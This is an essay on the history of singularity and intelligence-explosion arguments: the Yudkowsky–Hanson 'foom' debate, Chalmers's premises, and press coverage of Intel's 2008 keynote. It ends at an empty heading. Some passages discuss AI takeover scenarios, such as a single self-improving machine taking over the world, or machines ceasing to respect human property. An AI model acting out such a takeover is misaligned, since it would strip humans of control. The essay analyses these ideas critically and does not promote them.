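Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one initial improvement produces ten in all and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces more than 100, and the rounds keep growing. The outcome depends on whether the average is above or below one. Nobody had measured that average in 2007, and it can't be inferred from chip prices.

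His example for the event horizon was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play as well as it does, but anyone could have predicted that it would beat an average player. People might likewise foresee the broad result of building a superintelligence without foreseeing its methods, and the institute's warnings about AI depend on this being possible.

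The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) recounts in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* that Yudkowsky himself predicted in a 1996 article that the singularity would come by 2021. Yudkowsky reasoned that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, so once AIs do the designing, each doubling halves the wait for the next. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing either the estimate or the hardware argument behind it.

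### Hanson's outside view

Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, distrusted detailed stories about the future. He borrowed the distinction between inside and outside views from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo. People who take the inside view predict how a project will go by imagining its steps, while those who take the outside view look at how similar cases turned out. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a June 2008 blog post, Hanson objected that almost everyone who wrote about the singularity took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors accumulate. A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a 33% chance of coming true.

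Hanson used past jumps in economic growth as comparable cases. He gave the figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his article for IEEE Spectrum's 2008 special report.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 by 2008 |

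He measured the hunter-gatherer era by population, which grew from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, a factor of 400 or nearly nine doublings. He relied mainly on economic historians' estimates of world output for the later eras.

If another jump of the same kind comes, the economy will grow 60 to 250 times faster than it does now, cutting its doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article gives "a week to a month". The difference may arise because, as Treder (2005) reports in *Next Big Thing*, Hanson's model treats the industrial transition as unfinished, with the doubling time slowly falling towards six years. The same speed-up applied to six years gives 9 to 37 days.

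The method is much less informative about when the jump will come. If an era normally lasts seven to ten doublings, the next era is already due. Hanson also considered an earlier era in which animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and by that standard he expected the jump by around 2075. That date would require six more doublings in 67 years, or one every 11 years, but at his stated 15 years each they would take until about 2098. A decade earlier, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had put the fast mode "roughly another century and a half" away. His estimates run from "overdue" to about 2150.

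Two jumps are also a small sample, and population and economic output are different things. Hanson himself called the result "a fantastic and radical prediction" in a mailing-list post, *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*. The argument is still useful because it makes a huge acceleration plausible without assuming anything about chips. Hanson also noted that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, even though computers improved greatly, which counts against Kurzweil's extension of his law to technology as a whole.

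He theorized that a machine able to replace human minds could cause the next jump. It would affect nearly everything, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. No single industry could have that effect, because improving one part of an economy brings diminishing returns. Even radical nanotechnology would only make manufacturing equipment cheaper, and manufacturing was less than a tenth of the American economy.

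Hanson thought the most likely route to a singularity was whole brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. Firms could copy emulated workers far faster than parents can raise children, and each worker would cost less as computing became cheaper. The economy would then grow faster and spend more on improving computers, even if no machine were smarter than a person.

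In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky replied that people can always pick the class of past cases that suits them, which he called "reference class tennis". Another contributor to the same blog had put the singularity among beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly had a 0% success rate. Past statistics give no basis for choosing between that class and Hanson's class of growth jumps. Hanson's theory of labour gives a reason to prefer growth jumps, but that theory is an inside view.

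### One machine or the whole economy

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts about the speed and spread of such a jump. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI's very rapid improvement of its own abilities.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

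The closest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build better tools for building better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved it. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that those insights come from a large community of builders and users. He questioned why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, would do better.

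Yudkowsky thought the better comparison was the evolution of the human brain, which let one species take over the planet. He cared about how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. A computer mouse helps an engineer work without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself would improve the system doing the design work.

Behind these examples were two pictures of the takeoff, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to something far more powerful:

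- **Local.** One project or machine pulls so far ahead that nobody else matters. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson described Yudkowsky's typical scenario as a harmless-looking machine in a basement that takes over the world after a weekend's growth.
- **Economy-wide.** Many firms improve AI together. They copy one another, share standards and buy each other's products, so growth speeds up everywhere and no single competitor dominates.

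Hanson listed factors that affect a leader's margin, including leaks of information, the number of competitors and how far past wins help with the next one, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. They disagreed on how those factors would balance once AI did the designing. Hanson pointed out that farmers and manufacturers had been easy to copy, so success was spread more evenly than in earlier transitions.

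AI development since then has looked more like Hanson's picture. Several companies build the leading systems with huge investments in chips, and rivals usually match an advance within months. That isn't decisive against Yudkowsky's scenario, which begins only when AI takes over its own design. In his 2013 technical report on the subject, he compares local with distributed explosions and, in one chapter, calls the underlying economics "An Open Problem".

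### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers thought academics had neglected the singularity because it sounded too speculative, and he tried to state the case carefully enough for them to attack it. By "AI" he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

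1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research. Chalmers defined the term narrowly because the conclusion would be true by definition if a defeater meant anything that prevents a singularity.

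He again used brain emulation to support the opening premise, arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation will behave intelligently. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so his argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious.

Chalmers left the time frame deliberately loose, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought the main obstacle was software, which made hardware trends a poor guide. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades (by about 2040), but he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over one-half. Prinz (2013), another philosopher, took the time frame to mean that superintelligence would not come in the lifetime of anyone then alive. That is stricter than what Chalmers wrote, because "within centuries" is an outer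 limit and many children born in 2010 can expect to see 2090.

A forecast this loose is hard to refute. It can give philosophers a reason to take the subject seriously, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to prepare this decade or leave the work to later generations. Hanson found the argument unnecessary because extending historical trends already gives vastly greater mental capacities within centuries.

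In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) says the argument relies on scientifically implausible growth assumptions and concludes that Chalmers fails to overcome the case for doubt. Allowing extra centuries does not fully answer this objection, because a process with shrinking gains can level off before it reaches AI++.

### Why the institute changed its vocabulary

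By 2012 the Singularity Institute was losing support because of its name. *Suggest alternate names for the “Singularity Institute”*, a post on its community forum, describes a potential donor who sent the institute's mission statement to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and, apparently without reading further, replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, which the statement hadn't mentioned. According to the post, the institute's researchers tended to be "Moore's Law agnostics", and an intelligence explosion does not depend on accelerating change.

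According to the post, the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book had caused the confusion, and the institute was very unlikely to change its name within a year. It changed the name in January 2013 anyway. Muehlhauser (2013) wrote in *We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" (MIRI)* that another reason was confusion with Singularity University, an education company that Kurzweil had co-founded and that had just bought the institute's annual Singularity Summit.

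Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, had already made the same change of terms in a paper with his colleague Anna Salamon. He shared it with the forum for comment in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* while it was under peer review, and a preprint followed in March 2012. An earlier draft set aside Moore's law, exponential trends and even the assumption that progress will accelerate. It claimed only a "significant probability" of human-level AI within a century, probably followed rather quickly by superintelligence.

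Muehlhauser and Salamon had several reasons for refusing to be more exact. Studies of forecasting show that nearly everyone except weather forecasters is overconfident, and experts often do little better than chance. Projecting from current progress can also mislead, because the pace of research may change. A man who digs 100 metres of a ten-kilometre ditch in a day seems likely to finish in 100 days, but twenty more diggers may join him tomorrow. AI research could likewise speed up if money and people poured in, or slow down if they left.

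These researchers thought brain emulation was more predictable because it mostly requires better versions of existing microscopes and computers. One reader of the draft pointed out that a schedule for emulation suggests only the latest date by which AI should arrive, since some other design could succeed much earlier.

These researchers still held a view despite their uncertainty. People must decide how much to save for retirement, or whether to pay for safety research, and those choices imply some estimate of when AI will arrive. Someone who plans as if it cannot arrive for thirty years is making a very confident forecast. By this reasoning, a wide range of dates demands more of people than a single year, because they have to prepare for both an early and a late arrival.

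### Szabo's feedback loop without a singularity

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for proposing "smart contracts", agreed in 2011 that computers help to improve later computers, a claim many sceptics deny. He wrote that they have done so since the first compilers and circuit-design programs, and that this might speed up economic growth for a time. But he thought the singularity was an incoherent and basically religious idea, and a handy way to market AI research to investors who like risky bets.

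He argued that every growth curve that looks exponential eventually flattens into an S-curve. Computation needs matter, and nobody can gather matter faster than light travels. The volume within reach therefore grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually outgrows that.

This limit may lie far above the human level, like the physical limits Kurzweil accepts. Szabo's better argument was about specialisation. Machines took over arithmetic, then accounting, then typesetting, and each skill had its own burst of growth. He expected a market of specialised programs to soundly beat any general intelligence, so there would be no single quantity called intelligence to explode.

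That prediction has not held up well, since the most widely used AI systems since 2022 have been general ones, and the same model can translate a letter, write a program and explain a tax form. Specialised programs still win at some tasks, such as chess, but customers have been willing to pay for general systems. Szabo's remark about investors has held up better, because it gives a reason for a company to endorse the singularity whether or not the idea is true.

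### What an endorsement leaves out

Yudkowsky's institute treated whether the singularity was coming as only half the question. Chalmers also divided the question in two, asking first whether an intelligence explosion will happen and then how to improve the chances of a good outcome. He wrote that it might cure all known diseases and end poverty, or it might end the human race.

A chipmaker might announce that machines will surpass people by 2035 and celebrate the medicine they will invent, without addressing whether the machines will be safe. If the institute is right about the danger, an early date is bad news because it leaves researchers less time to work out how to make such machines safe. Good raised an early version of this concern in his proviso that the machine be docile.

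The institute also meant something specific by safety. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a machine whose final goals and behaviour are good for people, however powerful it is relative to everyone else. Keeping several companies in competition therefore doesn't solve the problem if none of them can give its machine the right goals. An endorsement that omits safety doesn't prove that the company has no plan, though, because a trade show speech may leave the subject out simply because the speech is short.

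Optimists can answer that the danger is exaggerated. In his IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson granted that machine minds could be selfish or even malevolent, but observed that few differences between people lead to war. Tall people do not fear that short people will murder them in their sleep, because the two groups trade, make friends and marry. Wars happen mostly between separate nations and ethnic groups, so robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate anyone. Human wages might collapse, but owners of land and businesses would grow rich so fast that a small part of their wealth could support everybody.

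The reply is reasonable for the world Hanson describes, where the machines are copies of human brains and power stays spread out. Even there, it depends on the assumption that machines doing nearly all the work will keep respecting the property of people who do almost none. It is much weaker for an AI trained from scratch, which need not share human motives, and it hardly applies if one system becomes far more capable than the rest. Disagreements about safety therefore often come from disagreements about whether the takeoff will be local.

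### Positions in 2025 and 2026

MIRI has become more alarmed without adopting a date. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to work on superintelligence. The institute originally tried to design a friendly AI, but its leaders now argue that nobody knows how to build one and that governments should stop companies from trying.

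The vocabulary of singularity research has spread well beyond the field. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* of great risks past a critical threshold but says that crossing it "is not inevitable". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would pack a century of technological progress into a decade. That would be extraordinarily fast, but much slower than an intelligence explosion that took a weekend. Forethought also asks which preparations people can safely put off, a question that matters most to those who don't know the date.

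In 2023 Hanson again called it unlikely that a single AI would suddenly improve itself and take over the world. His theory can be tested without agreeing on what intelligence is. He expected that within three years of a noticeable break from normal growth, the world economy would be doubling every year. In 2025 it grew by roughly 3%, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years.

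## Intel's 2008 endorsement and how it was received

On 21 August 2008, Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, closed the company's developer conference in San Francisco with a keynote about machines overtaking people. Headlines soon reported that Intel, the world's largest chipmaker, predicted this would happen by 2050. This seemed to be the kind of detailed story about the singularity that Hanson had warned against two months earlier. Rattner was more careful in the speech itself, and the official transcript listed in Intel's *Press Kit* (2008), "Crossing the Chasm between Humans and Machines", differs from the headlines in several ways.

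### Where the forty years came from

Intel was celebrating its fortieth anniversary. Rattner told the audience he could have given a retrospective but thought it would be more fun to look forty years ahead. In that future, he said, "many people think that machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence." He asked whether this sounded too fantastic to believe, then played a video of Kurzweil.

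The transcript leaves out the video, but Shiels's BBC News report, *The dawn of intelligent machines*, quotes part of it. Kurzweil said the question was not "if or when" machines would become more intelligent than humans, but what it would take for people to make it happen. This was an odd remark, since Kurzweil is best known for predicting the year it would happen.

After the video, Rattner defined the singularity as the point when machine intelligence will surpass human intelligence. He said "it might be only a few decades away" because technology advances exponentially, and he repeated Kurzweil's claim that the next hundred years would bring about 20,000 years of progress.

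Rattner offered no calculation of his own. He took the reasoning from Kurzweil and the 40-year timeline from Intel's 40th anniversary, so he might have chosen a different timeline at a different anniversary.

He also defined the singularity more narrowly than Kurzweil, as machines overtaking human intelligence without merging with people. Forty years from 2008 is 2048, 19 years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029.

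### What Intel showed on stage

Rattner began with transistors because his argument required chips to keep improving. Chipmakers label each manufacturing generation with a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Intel was then selling 45-nanometre chips and preparing 32-nanometre ones. Rattner said that silicon had come very close to a limit at 45 nanometres, and that Intel's engineers had avoided it by changing the materials in the transistor's gate, the part that switches the current on and off. He asked whether silicon could sustain exponential growth for forty more years.

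Mike Garner, who managed Intel's work on new materials, answered with a list of options, including a "tri-gate" transistor that rises above the surface of the chip, compounds such as gallium indium arsenide, carbon nanotubes, and devices that use an electron's spin instead of its charge. Garner expected CMOS, the standard design for silicon circuits, to remain the main technology for many years. He said researchers looking for its successor were in the same position as those trying to invent the transistor in the 1940s. His candid answer gave the audience little reason to count on forty more years of growth.

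Computers also have to move data, and electrical wires waste more energy as data rates rise. Brian Koch, a researcher from the University of California, Santa Barbara, showed a laser about a millimetre long on a silicon chip, sending 3.2 billion bits a second. His colleagues had built a modulator that could encode 40 billion bits a second onto a laser beam. They hoped to send a trillion bits a second down one fibre by combining 25 such beams at different wavelengths.

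Jan Rabaey, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, then predicted that in about ten years there would be 1,000 radios for every person on Earth, most of them hidden inside everyday objects. There would not be enough frequencies for that many radios under the existing system, in which regulators assign fixed bands that often go unused. Rabaey proposed radios that would sense which frequencies were free, move to them, and relay one another's signals instead of interfering.

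Alanson Sample, a graduate student working at Intel for the summer, lit a bulb by sending about 60 watts through the air over two feet, with about 75% efficiency. Rattner imagined laptops and phones that would charge whenever they came near a transmitter.

The talk had drifted far from its subject by then, and Rattner asked, half joking, whether it wasn't supposed to be about machine and human intelligence. He then brought on the robots.

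The first was Herb, a wheeled robot built by Intel's Pittsburgh lab and Carnegie Mellon University. Herb used a laser to steer around obstacles and cameras in its elbow to find black plastic mugs on a table. It worked out a safe grip, planned the movement of its arm and put the mugs in a basket, all without human control. Its designers wanted to move robots out of factories and into homes, where objects don't stay in fixed places.

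Joshua Smith, from Intel's Seattle lab, showed a robot hand that could sense an object before touching it. The hand detects changes in an electric field, as some fish do. It followed a moving apple without a camera, then handed the apple to Rattner. Two technology writers made the hand sound sinister. One called it "predatory", and the other imagined a robot reaching for his neck.

Rattner then turned to making people more like machines. Tan Le, president of Emotiv, had brought a headset that measures electrical signals at the scalp, and a volunteer named Zack used it to play a computer game in front of 4,000 people. He drove off spirits by making a scary face and lifted a rock by thinking about lifting it, but when he tried to raise a broken bridge, it stalled. "I've seen this work," Rattner told the audience. The headset may have detected the scary face from Zack's facial muscles rather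 than his brain, since sensors on the scalp pick up electrical activity from both.

The last demonstration was "programmable matter", which Rattner compared to magic. Jason Campbell of Intel's Pittsburgh lab wanted to build objects out of millions of tiny robots called catoms, which would roll over one another to change the object's shape. A phone could shrink to fit a pocket and spread out into a keyboard and screen. Campbell had early prototypes, cylinders ringed with electromagnets, and he showed in public for the first time the glass hemispheres that might one day form the shells of spherical catoms. The finished idea appeared only in a video, and the two "phones" he held up were plastic models.

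None of the demonstrations involved general reasoning. Herb came closest, because it chose which mug to pick up and how, but its designers had already given it a model of a mug. No machine on stage learned an unfamiliar task, held a conversation or helped design another machine.

The demonstrations were better evidence that people and machines would work together more closely than that machines would surpass people. A machine arguably needs fast chips, good senses and capable hands before it can equal people in the physical world, and Moore had made much the same point about fingers when he told IEEE Spectrum earlier that year that he doubted the singularity. But a robot could have every technology in the keynote and still be unable to follow a simple argument. At the end, Rattner conflated closer cooperation with machdiness surpassing people. He had by then dropped his earlier qualifiers,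 "might" and "many people think", and said that Intel was making "steady progress toward Ray Kurzweil's singularity" and that humans and machines were moving closer together, "to ultimately reach that point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence."

### From "many people think" to "Intel predicts"

Intel (2008) issued a press release the same day headlined "Intel CTO Says Gap between Humans, Machines Will Close by 2050". The year 2050 does not appear in the transcript and seems to come from adding forty years to 2008 and rounding up.

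The release is much more cautious than its headline. It quotes Rattner as saying "there is speculation" that progress may be speeding up and that machines "could even overtake humans in their ability to reason". In the opening sentence, Intel promises only that technology will bring "man and machine much closer together" by 2050, which might just mean better headsets and friendlier robots. The headline doesn't make clear whether Intel meant that the "gap" would close because machines become as intelligent as people or because people find them easier to use.

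Intel's publicists probably wrote the release before the speech. It names Randy Breen as the Emotiv executive who joined Rattner on stage, but in the transcript the guest is Tan Le. The release's "speculation" quotation does not appear in the transcript either. According to the release, Herb could recognise faces and follow instructions as vague as "please clean this mess", but on stage it cleared away mugs of a kind it could already recognise.

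Reporters could draw on both the speech and the release, and they treated the hedges differently. Shiels also interviewed Rattner. ITPro's *IDF 2008* (2008) quoted Rattner's stage remarks almost word for word, but its opening attributed the forecast to Intel. Smalley's *Rattner* (2008), a report for the hardware site bit-tech, copied the release's hedged quotation under an incautious headline. The Register's mocking *Intel CTO demos building blocks of shapeshifting robots* (2008) gave a later date than any other account. TechCentral.ie's *Intel predicts AI within forty years* (2008) printed something Rattner did not say.

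| Where | Wording | Whose view it appears to be |
|---|---|---|
| Rattner on stage | "many people think" machines will surpass people | Unnamed people's |
| Intel's release, quotation | "There is speculation" that machines "could" overtake people | Unnamed people's |
| Intel's release, headline | The gap "Will Close by 2050" | Rattner's |
| Shiels | Machines "could surpass the peak of human intelligence" by 2050 | Intel's |
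| ITPro | Far superior AI is "an achievable reality" | Intel's |
| Smalley, headline | "Machines more intelligent than us by 2050" | Rattner's |
| The Register | The singularity is "as little as 50 years away" | Rattner's |
| TechCentral.ie | "machines from Intel will surpass human intelligence" | Rattner's, as a plan for Intel |

As the prediction was repeated, its attribution changed more than its date. Rattner was reporting an opinion held by others, but Intel attributed it to him in its headline. Journalists then attributed it to Intel, which was reasonable because he was speaking for the company at its own event.

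Rattner's interview with the BBC probably encouraged them. He told Shiels there was "no question" that one of the most likely developments of the next forty years was that machine and human intelligence would "come much closer together". He predicted only that the two would become closer, and "one of the most likely" makes the prediction less certain than "no question" suggests.

TechCentral.ie's misquotation was a bigger change because it turned a general forecast into a plan for Intel's own products. The site reported that Intel itself would create "true artificial intelligence" within forty years. A transcript error cannot explain the difference, since ITPro also recorded Rattner saying "many people think". More likely, a reporter shortened "machine intelligence" to "machine intel" in his notes and later misread it. Techpartner.news ran the same story as *Intel predicts AI within forty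 years*, so the misquotation appeared on at least two sites.

TechCentral.ie got the other famous number wrong too. It reported Rattner as saying that the next century would be like the last 20,000 years of human history, but he had said the next 20,000 years. Most of the last 20,000 years passed before anyone invented writing, so the misreported version amounts to far less progress than Kurzweil forecast.

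The Register's figure of fifty years has no obvious source in the speech either. The only "50 years" in the transcript is Campbell's old estimate of how long programmable matter would take.

### How supporters received the keynote

Stephen Shankland reported the speech for CNET in a teasing tone, hoping that Intel had "warned the Luddites and pessimists away at the door". He wrote that Rattner had presented the demonstrations as evidence that the singularity was impending. Kurzweil's news site, KurzweilAI, drew attention to the story, and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes nanotechnology, picked it up from there. A contributor signing as Jim told the institute's readers that Kurzweil's concept had "garnered support" from Intel's chief technology officer, but did not comment on the date or the demonstrations.

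Wood gave the keynote more thought in a blog post nine days later, which linked to the official video and to a slide-by-slide commentary on the website Singularity Hub. He found the subject hugely important but observed that software was arguably the biggest unknown, and Rattner had said little about it. Software matters because faster chips do not help much if a program's workload grows even faster.

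As an example, Wood cited a calculation that Yudkowsky had publicised, made by Geordie Rose of the quantum-computing company D-Wave. In this calculation, thirty years of better mathematics sped up factoring a 75-digit number more than thirty years of better hardware did. IBM's Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer still in use in 2007, would need ten years with the best method known in 1977, while an Apple II, a home computer from 1977, would need only three years with the best method known in 2007.

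Factoring is an unusually favourable case, since mathematicians can state the problem exactly and check the answer at once. But it shows how a forecast of superhuman AI based on hardware could be wrong in either direction. The forecast could be too late, because the computers of 2008 might already have been fast enough with the right program, or too early, because nobody might have found that program by 2048.

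The Singularity Institute responded to Rattner by inviting him to speak at its annual conference in October. Its announcement, *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), posted by Yudkowsky, named Rattner and Kurzweil as keynote speakers. According to the announcement, Rattner had explained in August "why he thinks the gap between humans and machines will close by 2050". The next lines quoted Rattner himself, including the words "many people think". KurzweilAI's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) repeated the claim about 2050 but left out the quotation, so its readers could not compare the claim with his words.

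The institute had good reason to welcome a famous name. Its earlier conferences had attracted plenty of press but lost money. The Stanford conference cost $110,000, and the 2007 one brought in only $50,000 from tickets. In 2008, donors including the investor Peter Thiel promised to give two dollars for every dollar of ticket sales.

In the post, Yudkowsky commented on the ticket price and the short talks, but not on the date. No named singularity researcher is known to have replied directly to Intel's forecast. This is a little surprising, because the institute's researchers distrusted both exact dates and arguments from Moore's law, and Rattner's keynote relied on Moore's law and Intel's headline gave a date.

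### Rattner at the Singularity Summit

The Summit took place on 25 October 2008 in a theatre in San Jose. The institute had promised that Rattner would examine whether the singularity was plausible, but his talk, "Countdown to Singularity", was mainly about whether chips could keep improving. Wood (2008), in *The Singularity will go mainstream*, reports that Rattner described breakthroughs likely to keep Moore's law going until at least 2020, and ideas for extending it further. Wood was impressed by Rattner's grasp of semiconductors.

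In *Will machines outsmart man?*, a Guardian article, Grossman (2008) reports that Rattner admitted Moore's law had "in some sense" ended the year before for transistors with silicon gates. But Intel's engineers had reinvented the transistor with new materials, and so "the arc of Moore's law brings the singularity ever closer."

Intel's example resembles Kurzweil's argument that a new technology always replaces an exhausted one, but it supports a smaller claim. For Kurzweil's argument to hold, something must replace the silicon chip as the chip replaced separate transistors. Intel had changed the material in one part of the transistor and was still making silicon chips. Such changes can keep a technology going for years without producing its successor.

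John Horgan, who had interviewed neuroscientists for IEEE Spectrum, told the audience that progress had been flat in many fields, including nuclear fusion, infectious disease, cancer, gene therapy and mental illness. He also accused singularity advocates of using language better suited to religion than to science. Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially but said that information technologies do, and that medicine was becoming one. Regulators have since approved gene therapies for several inherited diseases, but no fusion plant supplies electricity to the public.

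Kurzweil's favourite example was the human genome project. Seven years into its fifteen-year schedule, scientists had read only 1% of the genome, yet they finished on time. An amount that doubles every year grows from 1% to more than 100% in seven years. This calculation works for sequencing because scientists knew the genome's length and could count the letters they had read. Intelligence had no similar measure, so nobody could say whether the machines of 2008 were at 1% or a millionth of that.

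Vinge was the speaker whose views conflicted most directly with Rattner's. He stood by his 2030 forecast, "barring major human disasters", but also said, "Classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed." He recommended that planners work through several possible futures instead of extending one curve, as Rattner was there to do, though Vinge did not aim the remark at him. Vinge also made a point that suited Intel better, which was that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the singularity closer, mostly without realising it, by improving products in their own industries because each improvement made money. On that view, Intel's engineers were contributing to the singularity whether or not the company endorsed it.

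Dharmendra Modha of IBM also spoke. His group had used a supercomputer with 32,768 processors to simulate 55 million neurons and 442 billion connections, about as many as in a rat's cortex. Wood came away believing that IBM had simulated "an entire rat brain" and that Modha expected to run a whole human brain at full speed by 2018. Grossman reports that Modha did not claim to have made a rat brain, and that he called any simulation a kind of "cartoon". As with Rattner, a listener who wanted to believe had dropped the qualification. No laboratory has simulated a human brain at full speed.

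In his blog post *Singularity Summit 2008*, Modha (2008) called Vinge's opening conversation the highlight of the day and simply listed Rattner among the other speakers.

By November, Rattner had made a forecast of his own. Grossman listed the dates as 2030 for Vinge, 2045 for Kurzweil and "before 2050" for Rattner. She suggested that such dates might be "personally significant", because a superhuman intelligence might cure ageing for anyone still alive. That explanation fits Vinge fairly well, since he would have been about 86 in 2030. Kurzweil would have to reach 97. It fits Rattner poorly, since he was 59 and would be about 101 in 2050.

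Grossman also asked people outside the Summit's circle. Peter Cochrane, a former head of research at the telephone company BT, thought that machine intelligence depended almost entirely on the number of networked sensors and that it should be "game over" by 2030. John McCarthy, who helped found the field of AI in the 1950s, called the singularity "nonsense". Cochrane and Rattner, both from industry, had similar expectations, but they were counting different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

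Wood left San Jose convinced that within a few years a business plan without a section on the singularity would look incompetent. He was right that the idea would spread beyond enthusiasts, but it took much longer than he expected.

### "Not inconceivable"

Rattner returned to the subject in September 2009 but this time gave no date. He said machines would show human-like abilities in a growing number of areas, particularly perception, though not to the extent that people do. He added that at some point, "assuming all kinds of advances and breakthroughs, it's not inconceivable" that machines would match human intelligence.

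Michael Malone, a columnist who had covered Silicon Valley for decades, quoted the whole statement in ABC News' *Exit Brain, Enter Computer* (2009). He counted "about six different ways" in which Rattner had hedged, and noted that journalists had written headlines about it anyway. HPCwire's *Intel CTO* (2009), for example, ran on 22 September under the headline "Machines Could Ultimately Match Human Intelligence". Malone replied "Well, yes, ultimately…" to a similar headline in Network World.

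In his 2008 keynote, Rattner talked about machines surpassing people within forty years. A year later, he said only that they might match people someday. He may have become more doubtful, or he may have been speaking more freely without a script or an anniversary to celebrate. The 2009 statement is probably the better guide to what he believed, because he was giving his own opinion instead of reporting other people's.

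Malone thought Rattner was, if anything, too conservative. Moore's law had continued past every obstacle he had seen engineers predict, and he expected it to hold beyond most of his readers' lifetimes. But he doubted that more speed would ever make a computer aware of itself. He wrote that the machines of 2009 were millions of times more powerful than the first ones but no more intelligent, "just faster, with more sophisticated software". His doubt about awareness is still hard to answer, but his dismissal of software now looks mistaken, because later systems gained their abilities by combining faster machines with more sophisticated programs.

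### What became of the demonstrations

The forecast Rattner attributed to "many people" cannot yet be judged because its forty-year period ends in 2048, but the technologies he presented have had time to succeed or fail.

| Shown in 2008 | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transistors beyond 32 nanometres | Intel sold tri-gate chips from 2012, and its rivals adopted similar designs. Silicon CMOS remains the standard |
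| Silicon photonics | Intel shipped optical links for data centres from 2016 and passed its plug-in module business to the manufacturer Jabil in 2023 |
| 1,000 radios per person | About 20 billion connected devices, or two to three per person |
| Wireless power | A few laptops have charged from special pads. Phones usually have to rest on the charger |
| Herb | Remained a research robot. Most robots in homes are vacuum cleaners |
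| Electric-field sensing | Mostly a research technique, though some factory robots use related sensors to avoid hitting people |
| Emotiv's headset | On sale from late 2009, a year later than promised. Emotiv still makes headsets, with researchers among its main customers |
| Programmable matter | No shape-shifting product on sale |

Intel did best with the chips and the lasers, which were closest to its own business. Garner's modest prediction that CMOS would remain the platform was the most accurate of the morning. Rattner's boast that nobody had missed any deadlines stopped being true when Intel's 10-nanometre chips reached volume production about three years late.

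Rabaey overestimated the number of radios by a factor of several hundred, but his proposal for sharing frequencies was more successful. Since 2020, automated databases have assigned commercial users whichever frequencies are free in one band of the American spectrum. Campbell told the audience that his estimate for programmable matter, which would let a phone turn into a keyboard, had fallen from fifty years to "a couple more years", but no such phone is in use eighteen years later.

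Rattner's presentation left out the technology that most advanced machine intelligence over the following years. In 2012, a neural network trained on two Nvidia graphics cards won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other researchers quickly adopted the approach. Of the technologies he did present, better transistors and optical links helped researchers build bigger systems, but wireless light bulbs and shape-shifting phones did not.

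The keynote's most promising evidence of machines acting on their own came in a passing remark by Dave Ferguson, one of Herb's designers. He mentioned that his team had won the 2007 Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars that Intel had helped sponsor. Ferguson later co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities.

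## Google, SoftBank and Arm: firms that put money behind the idea

Intel's endorsement consisted of little more than a keynote and a press release. Google and SoftBank, a Japanese technology and investment group, spent money on projects linked to the singularity. Google gave a summer school between $250,000 and $1 million, while SoftBank paid $32 billion for the British chip designer Arm. An acquisition that large carries a financial risk that a speech does not. But people buy companies for several reasons, so a purchase can show that the buyer expects AI to matter without showing much confidence in a particular year for the singularity.

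### What Google paid for

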